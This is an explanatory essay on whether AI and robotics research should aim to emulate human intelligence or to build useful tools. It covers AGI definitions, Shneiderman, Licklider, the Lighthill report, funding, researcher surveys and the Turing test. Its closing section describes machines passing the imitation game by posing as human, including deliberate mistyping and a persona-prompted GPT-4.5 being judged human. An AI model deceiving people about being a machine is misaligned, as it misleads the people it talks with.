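# Human-like Intelligence or Useful Machines: The Debate over What Robotics and AI Research Should Aim At

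## Two aims for robotics and AI research

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have worked towards two aims. The emulation aim is to reproduce human abilities in a machine, either to understand those abilities or to match them. The application aim is to build systems that people use to solve a stated problem, such as laying out a building or washing dishes. Many laboratories pursue both. The dispute is over which aim should decide what gets funded, what counts as success, what robots look like and how much machines do without human approval.

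Those who aim first to emulate human intelligence usually expect useful machines to follow. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) predict in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a system with all the cognitive abilities of people would open up "countless applications", including universal assistants and new scientific tools. Those who put applications first doubt that most problems need such a machine, and add that designs copied from people often serve users badly.

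The argument is hard to follow because "human-like intelligence" covers at least five separate choices: whether a machine thinks by the same processes as a person, whether it performs as well as one, how wide a range of tasks it can do, how much it does without supervision, and whether it has a human shape. A designer can make each choice independently.

### Five choices in one phrase

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls intelligence *human-like* if it works by processes resembling those of people, and *human-level* if it performs as well as a person, by whatever process. It describes the two as "logically independent". A chess program that beats the world's best players by searching through millions of positions is well past human level at chess but is not human-like, because no human player searches that way. Programs can also be human-like without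 reaching human level. Researchers wrote ACT-R and Soar, which are called cognitive architectures, to model how human memory and decision-making fit together. Such a model can follow human thinking closely on a laboratory task and still do far less than a person can.

The emulation aim therefore contains two research programmes that would fund different work. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want the field to focus on the processes behind intelligence. They argue that a definition based on performance gives no guidance about what to build, and that test scores cannot separate what a system is able to learn from what its training data contained. Burnell and colleagues take ten faculties from research on human cognition, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, but assess only what a system can accomplish in each. They leave the mechanism open because some features of human thinking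 may not matter in a machine. The objection about test scores still holds, but the one about guidance is now weaker because the developers of the strongest current models built them by pursuing performance.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plays at a superhuman level but does nothing else. A large language model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain a poem, but it has no body. Whether lacking a body makes it less general depends on the definition. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 that a general system must have cognitive abilities and must also be able to recognize, for instance, when to ask a person for clarification. In their definition, physical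 abilities add to a system's generality but are not required. Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found these two categories too coarse and, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposed five levels, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that people do.

All of these scales measure generality against people, which some researchers reject. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer plays much better using a program that is not especially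 hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is partly between a claim about what a brain could learn in principle and a claim about what a person manages to learn in a lifetime. The second is more relevant to choosing a research aim. Even within a lifetime, an ordinary educated adult learns to do a wide enough range of things to be worth copying, as Goldfeder and colleagues more or less grant.

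Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their scale starts from a system that can act only as its user dictates. A Waymo driverless car has a great deal of autonomy, since it drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel, but it has very little generality. A language model in a plain chat window has great generality but little autonomy, since it can discuss nearly anything but stops after each reply until the user sends another message. Developers can add autonomy without changing the underlying model. When Anthropic gave its Claude 3.5 model the means to read screenshots, move a cursor and click, the model could start to work as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision.

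Human form is the easiest of the five to separate from the rest. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs, and a company could build one whose only job is to lift crates from a cart onto a conveyor belt. Conversely, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. A robot would need a good deal of physical and practical generality to pass, but it could have wheels instead of legs. Roboticists separately debate whether a human body is nonetheless the best one for such work.

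### What people mean by AGI

The term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, combines several of these choices, and authors combine them in different ways. Most broadly, it means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in practically any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested the phrase in 2001 as the title of a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. That book's definition also required some self-understanding, "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made.

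Later definitions focused more on work and money. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires autonomy and performance but no particular process or body. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". It also discusses a similar concept from expert surveys, *high-level machine intelligence*, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Subasioglu and Subasioglu mention an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly put AGI at the point where OpenAI's systems earn more than $100 billion in profit, a condition that a very profitable narrow product could meet.

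Definitions of AGI also differ in their standard of comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in a definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require it to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. People can therefore reach opposite verdicts on similar systems. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, at 57% of the way to AGI and found it weakest at storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, argued that frontier language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence.

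*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance definitions of AGI are weak because the party announcing AGI usually picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. It also gives the best defence of such definitions, which is that once a system produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid occupations, insisting on some further ingredient starts to look like metaphysics. That defence is persuasive about usefulness, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how people think, or help decide whether the system should act on its own or be built with legs.

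### Shneiderman's two goals

The distinction between emulation and application owes much to Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has spent most of his career on how people use computers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he restates a division he drew in 2020 between "emulating human behavior", which he calls AI science, and "developing useful applications", which he calls AI engineering. He considers both goals valuable but criticizes designers who apply lessons from the first to the second.

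A scientist who wants to understand conversation or walking has good reason to build a machine that resembles a person, because the experiment tests that resemblance. A designer trained in that tradition may then mistakenly assume that a product should also resemble a person, with a face, a personality and initiative. The customer may have wanted something easy to understand, predict and control. In a 2021 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman gives the example of an older person who needs help with the dishes. Conventional AI thinking leads to a mobile robot that clears the table, carries the plates to an ordinary dishwasher and brings them back on request. He would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in without waiting for anyone.

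Shneiderman's argument for human control is the older part of his case. In early 1997 he held public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who was promoting software agents that take the initiative because they know the user's interests. He wanted software that its users understand and direct. He does not oppose automation as such, and his framework treats automation and human control as two separate scales. A digital camera can be high on both because software handles much of the work while the photographer still gets the picture she wants.

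Some of Shneiderman's evidence concerns autonomy rather than emulation. In his 2021 article, he blames an "autonomy-first" approach for stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The flight-control software on the 737 MAX did one narrow thing and did not resemble a human pilot at all, so those crashes are a reason to worry about autonomy without adequate human control but have no bearing on human-like process, generality or form. Parts of the article are also out of date. Shneiderman wrote that humanlike social robots remained novelties and that chatty tutoring avatars had given way to courses in which students chart their own progress. By 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could list digital companions and AI tutors among the products built on language models, though a product that sells well can still serve its users poorly. Shneiderman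 also rejected the idea that machines can exceed any meaningful notion of human intelligence, which is now much harder to defend with respect to performance. His point about design does not depend on that claim, because a user might still want to be in charge of a machine that could outdo them at every step.

A harder problem for the division is that many people now building general systems say they are doing it for the applications. OpenAI's charter defines its goal in terms of economically valuable work. For such a company, human-level generality is a means to useful applications, and its disagreement with Shneiderman is a factual one about whether pursuing generality works. There is still some common ground, since Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure machines against the whole range of human cognition, warn that such measurement does not replace testing a system on the actual job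 before deploying it.

### Dartmouth, Licklider and Engelbart

Both aims go back to the first years of the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called for a two-month, ten-person study in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that researchers can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Their list of topics mixed process with performance. It included how a network of hypothetical neurons might form concepts, which is close to a question about brains, and how to measure the complexity of a calculation, which is a question for mathematicians. The proposal names no users for the machines and no practical problem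 for them to solve.

Five years later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs, and spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable units, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that nobody had planned for, while the computer would turn hypotheses into models, run them against data and do the clerical work. Licklider distinguished this partnership from the "semi-automatic" systems of his day,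 in which operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he was content to concede the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". So in one of the founding texts of the application aim, he took human-level machines for granted and argued about what to build in the meantime. His case for the partnership rests on people and computers being good at different things, so it weakens as machines catch up. Anyone who wants the partnership to be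 permanent needs another reason for it, such as Shneiderman's view that people must stay responsible for what their machines do.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) gave the application aim a research plan. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. He imagined an architect at a screen, designing a building on a steep hillside. The computer draws the excavation as the architect specifies it and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also made a bolder claim, that human effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". If he was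 right, better tools and methods could bring large gains without any machine that thinks like a person.

The two traditions were never isolated from each other. A few months before that report, Engelbart (1962) wrote in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* that artificial intelligence research was perhaps the most useful guide for his own programme's early work, and he cited papers by McCarthy and Minsky, two of the four men who wrote the Dartmouth proposal.

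### What each side needs to be true

Neither aim needs a proof that the other is worthless. To deserve priority, though, each depends on claims about the world that could turn out false. The case for putting emulation first needs most of these:

- Comparison with people is a sound measure of progress, and success on the tests carries over to work outside them.
- A system with general abilities solves practical problems better, or more cheaply, than systems built for one problem each.
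- In places laid out for people, a human body repays its cost and difficulty. (Only the case for humanoids needs this.)
- People can keep control of machines that match human abilities and act on their own.

The case for putting applications first needs most of these:

- Funders and researchers can pick out problems worth solving, and a technical system is the right remedy for them.
- Users do better with tools they understand and direct than with machines that behave like people.
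- Machines that help workers bring benefits that machines replacing them would not.
- Limits on what a system can do, or may do unsupervised, reduce the danger without giving up most of the benefit.

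## How funders and researchers choose an aim

Researchers usually choose between emulation and application when they apply for funding. The research council, ministry or company offering the money has usually announced a purpose for it, such as automating assembly lines. Researchers write proposals to fit, often by using the funder's terms to describe work they already wanted to do. Reviewers rank the proposals by how well they serve the purpose, and later judge the results the same way. The winners buy equipment and hire students, who learn that laboratory's problems and methods, and some of those students go on to review other people's proposals. A purpose can therefore shape a field long after the first grants have run out.

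Chance also affects the choice of aim. A position paper against treating AGI as AI's north star, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), lists the "goal lottery" as one of six traps. In this trap, incentives, circumstances or luck decide which goals researchers adopt, regardless of the goals' merit. Salvaggio (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*: research that depends on consumer data and social media metrics because both are plentiful. He is criticising the pursuit of AGI, but the point applies equally to the application aim, since many useful-sounding products exist because somebody already had the data.

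Which committee reads a proposal also matters. An engineering committee can reasonably ask for a machine's practical use, while a science committee can accept that building it may explain something. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, paid for AI through its Engineering Board. Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie disagreed about this arrangement while debating a report that later damaged AI's standing in Britain. Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wanted a panel under the Science Board to fund basic AI research together with linguistics and the psychology of thought. Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, wanted the machine-oriented work to stay with the engineers.

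### The Lighthill report

By 1972 the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main British centres, and Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding. The next year the council published his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), together with a rebuttal and three shorter comments.

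Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motive. Category A, for advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, translating, assembling products or working out chemical structures. He wanted funders to judge this work as they would any other automation. Category C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models that scientists could compare with data about brains and behaviour. In the present debate, Category A corresponds to the application aim and Category C to the scientific half of the emulation aim.

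Category B covered everything that claimed to connect the other two categories. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and Lighthill defined a robot as a device that "mimics a certain range of human functions" without trying to replace people in any useful activity. His argument relied heavily on this definition. Once a robot did something useful, it moved to category A, so the robots left in B were useless by definition, and researchers could justify them only by what they contributed to A and C. Michie noticed this effect and pointed out that Lighthill had put parcel-packing robots in A and computer chess in B.

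Lighthill still had evidence against the work itself. His main technical point was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each of *r* steps, it faces *nʳ* possible paths, so ten options over ten steps give ten billion. Researchers kept the search manageable with heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and Lighthill observed that the good ones came from people who knew the subject. The DENDRAL program, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, succeeded because its makers had built a great deal of chemical knowledge into it. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player using a formula people had written for judging positions. General problem-solving programs, which lacked such knowledge, had disappointed the people who tried them on real problems.

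Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. Britain's Air Registration Board, which required a failure rate below one in ten million, had certified an automatic landing system built with classical control methods. The system landed aircraft better than pilots did and used nothing from AI research. Robots with a camera and a mechanical hand needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Lighthill expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with the useful robots going to industry and the useful models to psychology and neuroscience. He thought funding for the rest would shrink.

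In a less serious part of his report, Lighthill wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. He offered as evidence that the robots played with bricks and looked at picture books. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

### The replies

Sutherland accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "basic". Its aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, including mechanisms that are too expensive for industry or that brains do not use. He also gave a scientific reason for building robots. A researcher who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done most of the work of seeing it. Researchers learned how messy raw camera images are, with false lines, missing edges and shadows, only when they tried to make machines interpret them.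 Sutherland also used the landing system to argue that an engineer ought to choose the cheapest solution, which may be intellectually dull, so a field that funded only applications would stop producing new general ideas.

Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft engineers and students of bird flight share the science of aerodynamics, and a wind tunnel is equipment for testing that science. Calling the building of wind tunnels the bridge between the two fields would confuse the apparatus with the theory, and he thought Lighthill had made the same mistake about robots. Michie also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, though he named them in his acknowledgements because he had read their papers. Michie thought researchers should pick the problems, and that others should judge them by how far they advanced computer programming. He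 had an interest in this arrangement because he ran a laboratory that wanted a new computer, but an outsider could apply his test.

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the categories left out what was, or should be, AI's main scientific activity: studying the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of both applications and how animals or people do it. He argued that the problem shapes the solution more than the solver does. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He agreed that a landing system didn't need AI to follow radio beams onto a clear runway, but argued that it would need AI to find a dirt strip by eye, tell it from a road and avoid the cows on it.

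McCarthy's general science of problem solving does not fit neatly under either aim, because he wanted neither to copy people nor to have a committee judge him by products. Such a science could lead to machines that are human-level but not human-like, a distinction drawn by Subasioglu and Subasioglu. It also needs a different kind of reviewer, one who can tell whether an experiment has taught anyone anything. McCarthy admitted that much AI research failed that test, because too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without coherently explaining how. He summed up the report by writing that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he added that this did not make everything in AI all right.

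Some commentators defended category B, but Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas Sutherland credited to AI, such as combining grammar with meaning when interpreting a sentence, were already familiar in machine translation research 16 years earlier. He said the only work left between studying people and making useful machines was making machines do "complicated and useless things".

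### What happened to the money

The historian Jon Agar found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects this with the council's worries about cost. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. By choosing a reviewer with this view, a funder partly decides what the review will conclude.

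According to a later overview of the symposium, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme began in September 1982 with a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which are programs like DENDRAL that are built around detailed knowledge of one subject. The meeting's conclusions became part of the Alvey Programme, a national programme of computing research. Large-scale funding therefore returned for the kind of AI that Lighthill had praised.

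It is hard to say how much damage the report did, because British AI already had problems. Even Sutherland, who wanted to support basic research, thought much of the country's work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending as much as £1 million at once because there were too few first-class people to use it, and he wanted to send students to the United States first.

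Lighthill's forecasts held up well for the period he was willing to discuss. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and nobody did. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, and he lost. But Lighthill refused to base any decision on what might happen after 2000. One large language model can now do machine translation, theorem proving and conversation, although he expected them to become separate specialities. A research council that followed his advice would have been right for at least 25 years and then badly placed. Public funders often plan in five-year programmes, and any of them could make the same mistake today, either by rejecting an aim that later succeeds or by backing one that later fails.

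### What governments ask of robots

In June 2011 President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative. Four US agencies, led by the National Science Foundation, offered up to $70 million for research on "co-robots", which would work beside people or cooperate with them. The term described how a robot would relate to its user and left its design open. A robot arm that hands parts to an assembly worker would qualify, as would a device that helps a patient relearn to walk, and neither needs to think or look like a person. The initiative's aim is close to Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and computers, although a researcher interested in human-like robots could still apply by arguing that people cooperate best with a machine whose behaviour they find familiar.

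The Chinese government now supports robotics both to develop commercial products and to make progress towards AGI, according to *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report describes a national commitment to *embodied AI*, meaning AI built into machines that act in the physical world, such as robots and drones. It contrasts China's willingness to try several routes to AGI with the American preference for large models.

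The scientific argument for the second reason, made in the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), is that a machine needs a body to develop general intelligence. (AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society.) Written text leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, such as how a full cup behaves when tilted. A system that only reads text or watches video learns which things go together, but a robot can push the cup and find out what causes what. The panel concedes that a body is sufficient for learning causes this way but not strictly necessary. In AAAI's accompanying survey, 31% of respondents chose to answer the questions on embodied AI, and 75% of those agreed that embodiment matters for the future of AI research. People interested in the subject were presumably more likely to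 answer them.

If the argument is right, a ministry can pursue both aims by funding one robot, because a robot that does useful work in a factory also collects experience that no text contains. But even when officials support both aims, the two conflict once somebody has to choose the robot's job. A factory owner would want it to repeat the same task all day without mistakes, while a researcher who wants general intelligence would want it to meet unfamiliar objects and fail in informative ways.

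Calling research useful also leaves open who benefits. In a May 2025 report on the city of Wuhan, the same centre said officials there wanted embodied AI to speed up scientific discovery, improve production, streamline commerce and help the state supervise social activities. All of these are applications in the sense used here, because each starts from a problem that somebody wants solved, though the people being supervised may not agree that there was a problem.

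### Private money

Companies now pay for much of the work that sets the field's direction. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. The 2026 report of the AI100 study, a century-long project in which an international panel assesses the field every five years, confirmed the pattern. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel found that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate frontier development and that investment in AI infrastructure is unprecedented in scale and speed.

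Robotics is moving the same way. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion from investors, who valued it at $39 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, that round was over fourteen times what the National Robotics Initiative's agencies offered to all roboticists in the United States in 2011.

Investors buy a share in future profits, which tends to favour general machines, because a robot that might one day do any manual job has a larger potential market than one that folds towels. Salvaggio argues that investment in the leading AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, so the companies have a reason to present each new model as a step towards it. But companies eventually have to sell something. A university group can publish for decades on a robot that nobody wants, while a firm with such a robot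 runs out of money. Firms are therefore under more pressure to build something useful than researchers funded by a research council are. That pressure may come late, however, because a company with patient investors can go for years without a working product.

Private funding also determines who can choose an aim. AAAI's panel noted that AI researchers are moving to companies because companies have the computing hardware, and that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. A professor who thinks the field has the wrong aim can still say so, but usually cannot build a rival system at the same scale.

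### What researchers publish

Engelberger, whose company made the first industrial robots, bluntly criticised academic robotics in *Whatever became of robotics research?* (2002). He reported that the Robotic Industries Association, the American trade body, was struggling to find research worth honouring, by which he meant research that promised some practical benefit. He dismissed robots with facial expressions, robots that walk and "yet another navigation algorithm". Paper after paper, he wrote, had no use except to be cited in the next one. He also complained that professors "unfettered by reality" were inventing projects for students who wanted only a degree.

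Engelberger also blamed robot manufacturers, who knew where the opportunities were but had cut long-range research when sales were weak. He proposed that the industry list worthwhile goals and give university laboratories seed money to pursue them, starting perhaps with better scene analysis, grippers and judgment. His favourite goal was a robot caregiver for elderly and infirm people, which he said needed "more D than R", meaning more development than research.

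Engelberger's examples have not turned out as he would have expected. Driverless cars depend on decades of work on navigation, and companies now spend heavily on making robots walk. The robot caregiver he thought was within reach in 2002 is still not an ordinary household product, which suggests that it needed a good deal of research. He was right that many papers lead to nothing useful, but he was not much better than the professors at telling which ones, and his list of goals would have been limited by the judgment of the people writing it.

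In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined how machine-learning researchers justify their work. They annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The researchers mostly justified their work by performance, generalization to new data, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty.

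The figure for social need is low partly because highly cited papers often introduce a general method, such as a faster way to train a neural network, which thousands of people then use for purposes its inventors never considered. Sutherland would have recognized this as successful basic research. Such a paper can contribute to a hospital's software without mentioning hospitals. The study is better evidence of what reviewers reward than of what research achieves. It suggests fairly strongly that reviewers do not reward the application aim, because authors would presumably have named a social need if doing so helped get their papers accepted. The papers are also dated, since all of them predate ChatGPT and the current wave of commercial products.

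### What researchers say they want

Researchers sound more practical in surveys than in their papers. AAAI's 2025 survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory, while 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. In the result people quote most often, 77% gave priority to systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while the other 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly (AAAI's report, quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Salvaggio cites the figure as a sign that most experts share his view that AGI distracts from better-defined goals.

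The answer doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a researcher can consistently want both AGI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Any system might have such a balance, including AGI, and a company building AGI would say that it wants both. The first option is also hard to reject, since almost nobody favours an unacceptable risk. Choosing it shows that a respondent would not pursue AGI regardless of the consequences, but not whether they would rather fund a general assistant or a better wheelchair. A smaller problem is that the 77% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, since they chose which themes to answer and slightly over 55% of them took the questions on reasoning.

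O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The survey did not define AGI, so some of that disagreement may reflect different understandings of the term. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI could make people impatient, or enthusiasts could hold both opinions for some other reason.

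The survey's questions about priorities bear more directly on the choice of aim. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. On government funding, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. These are preferences among applications, however, and someone who wants more money for medical AI might still believe that building a general system is the quickest way to develop it. One respondent, asked for a single greatest worry, complained that the field had the wrong goals because AI already helped with intellectual tasks "while I want AI to do my laundry". Either a specialised laundry machine or a humanoid robot that does laundry would meet that complaint.

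Opinions on such matters are not very firm. At the 2019 and 2020 meetings of ICRA, a major robotics conference, organizers held debates modelled on the Oxford Union's. Two speakers argued for each proposition and two against, and the audience voted before and after. About 400 people attended in 2019 and 1,100 in 2020, when the conference was online. One proposition in 2019, which McCarthy might have supported, was that the spread of deep learning was hindering scientific insight into robotics. In 2020, one proposition was that household robots had failed because their makers misunderstood how people and robots interact, and another was that robotics research relies too much on benchmark datasets and simulation.

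Wang, Tang and colleagues report in *The future of robotics research* that majority opinion shifted notably in some votes, and that some speakers won people over to positions the speakers did not hold themselves. Each session lasted 80 minutes. If a good speaker can change roboticists' minds that quickly with an argument she doesn't believe, then the priorities they report in a survey are fairly easy to change. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to hold more debates. It is also a reason for funders not to treat any single poll of researchers as the field's settled judgment.

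### Who else has a say

The AI100 panel found in 2026 that AI is reshaping the lives of billions of people while, in Smith's summary, "the public has had little say in how it is developed and deployed". Salvaggio gives the example of labour unions, which have had very little input into whether researchers should aim for AGI, even though most people who discuss AGI agree that it would transform work.

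Consulting the public would probably change more than the wording of grant announcements. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of people in the United Kingdom. Both groups named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three leading harms of AI. But fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. The exact gap is uncertain because the survey of researchers was worldwide and the public survey was British. Still, researchers who set out to solve people's problems with AI should expect to meet many people who doubt that AI is the solution.

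In the 1973 symposium, five professors and senior scientists argued about what machines were for, but nobody spoke for the people who would work with those machines or lose work to them. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, came closest to doing so. He thought the main value of AI was in helping people understand human thought, and he warned that if automation developed without this understanding, it was likely to "inflict multiple injuries on human society".

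## How tests and competitions define success

A funded project still has to turn its aim into something researchers can work on from day to day, usually through a test. The test's designer chooses a task, a way to score it and something to compare the score with. For example, the aim "make machines see" might become "label more of these 10,000 photographs correctly than last year's best program did." Researchers can then try different changes and keep those that raise the score, without having to agree on what seeing is. But they also keep changes that help nobody outside the laboratory, and they neglect work that doesn't affect the score.

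### The Turing test and artificial birds

The best-known test in AI compares a machine with a person. In a 1950 paper, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game. In the version researchers now usually play, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He may not have meant the game as a research programme. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM, his student Robin Gandy recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish and thought of it as propaganda. Some researchers nevertheless adopted the game as a goal, and a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass it.

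Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that trying to pass the Turing test was damaging the field. They compared it with the early history of flight, when inventors spent centuries trying to build machines that flew like birds, with flapping wings and sometimes a beak. Hayes and Ford thought this was sensible at first, because nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. But progress came when engineers stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability, steering and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems and solved them one at a time. Engineers worked out the principle of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, from experiments with artificial flyers, and only then could anyone recognize an airfoil in a gull's wing. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but none would pass a Turing test for flight, because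 they still can't do things birds can, such as land on a branch.

The analogy with flight depends on having another way to measure success. Aircraft builders could stop copying birds because they could measure how far a machine flew and how much it carried. Intelligence has no equally simple measure. Hayes and Ford reply that it doesn't need one, since researchers in computer vision, for example, can define and solve their own problems without trying to build a complete artificial mind. Whether that is enough depends on whether general intelligence can be split into parts, as the Wrights split flight. The history since 1995 fits their argument poorly. They suspected that human conversation might always be beyond computers, but developers got machines to converse by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, which is closer to imitating people than Hayes and Ford would have recommended.

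Hayes and Ford's criticisms of the imitation game as an experiment have held up better. Psychology students learn never to design a study that succeeds by finding no difference, because a better observer might have found one. If a judge can't tell the machine from the person, the machine may be intelligent or the judge may have asked poor questions. The game also doesn't measure partial progress. And it favours deception, since a machine must hide any inhuman talents it has. Hayes and Ford wrote that passing would take "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test contest, deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed.

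Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game properly with modern systems. Interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and a machine simultaneously, on a split screen, and then chose which one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they chose correctly only 27% of the time, well below Turing's 70%. With the same instructions, interrogators took Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time, a rate not statistically different from that of the people it competed against.

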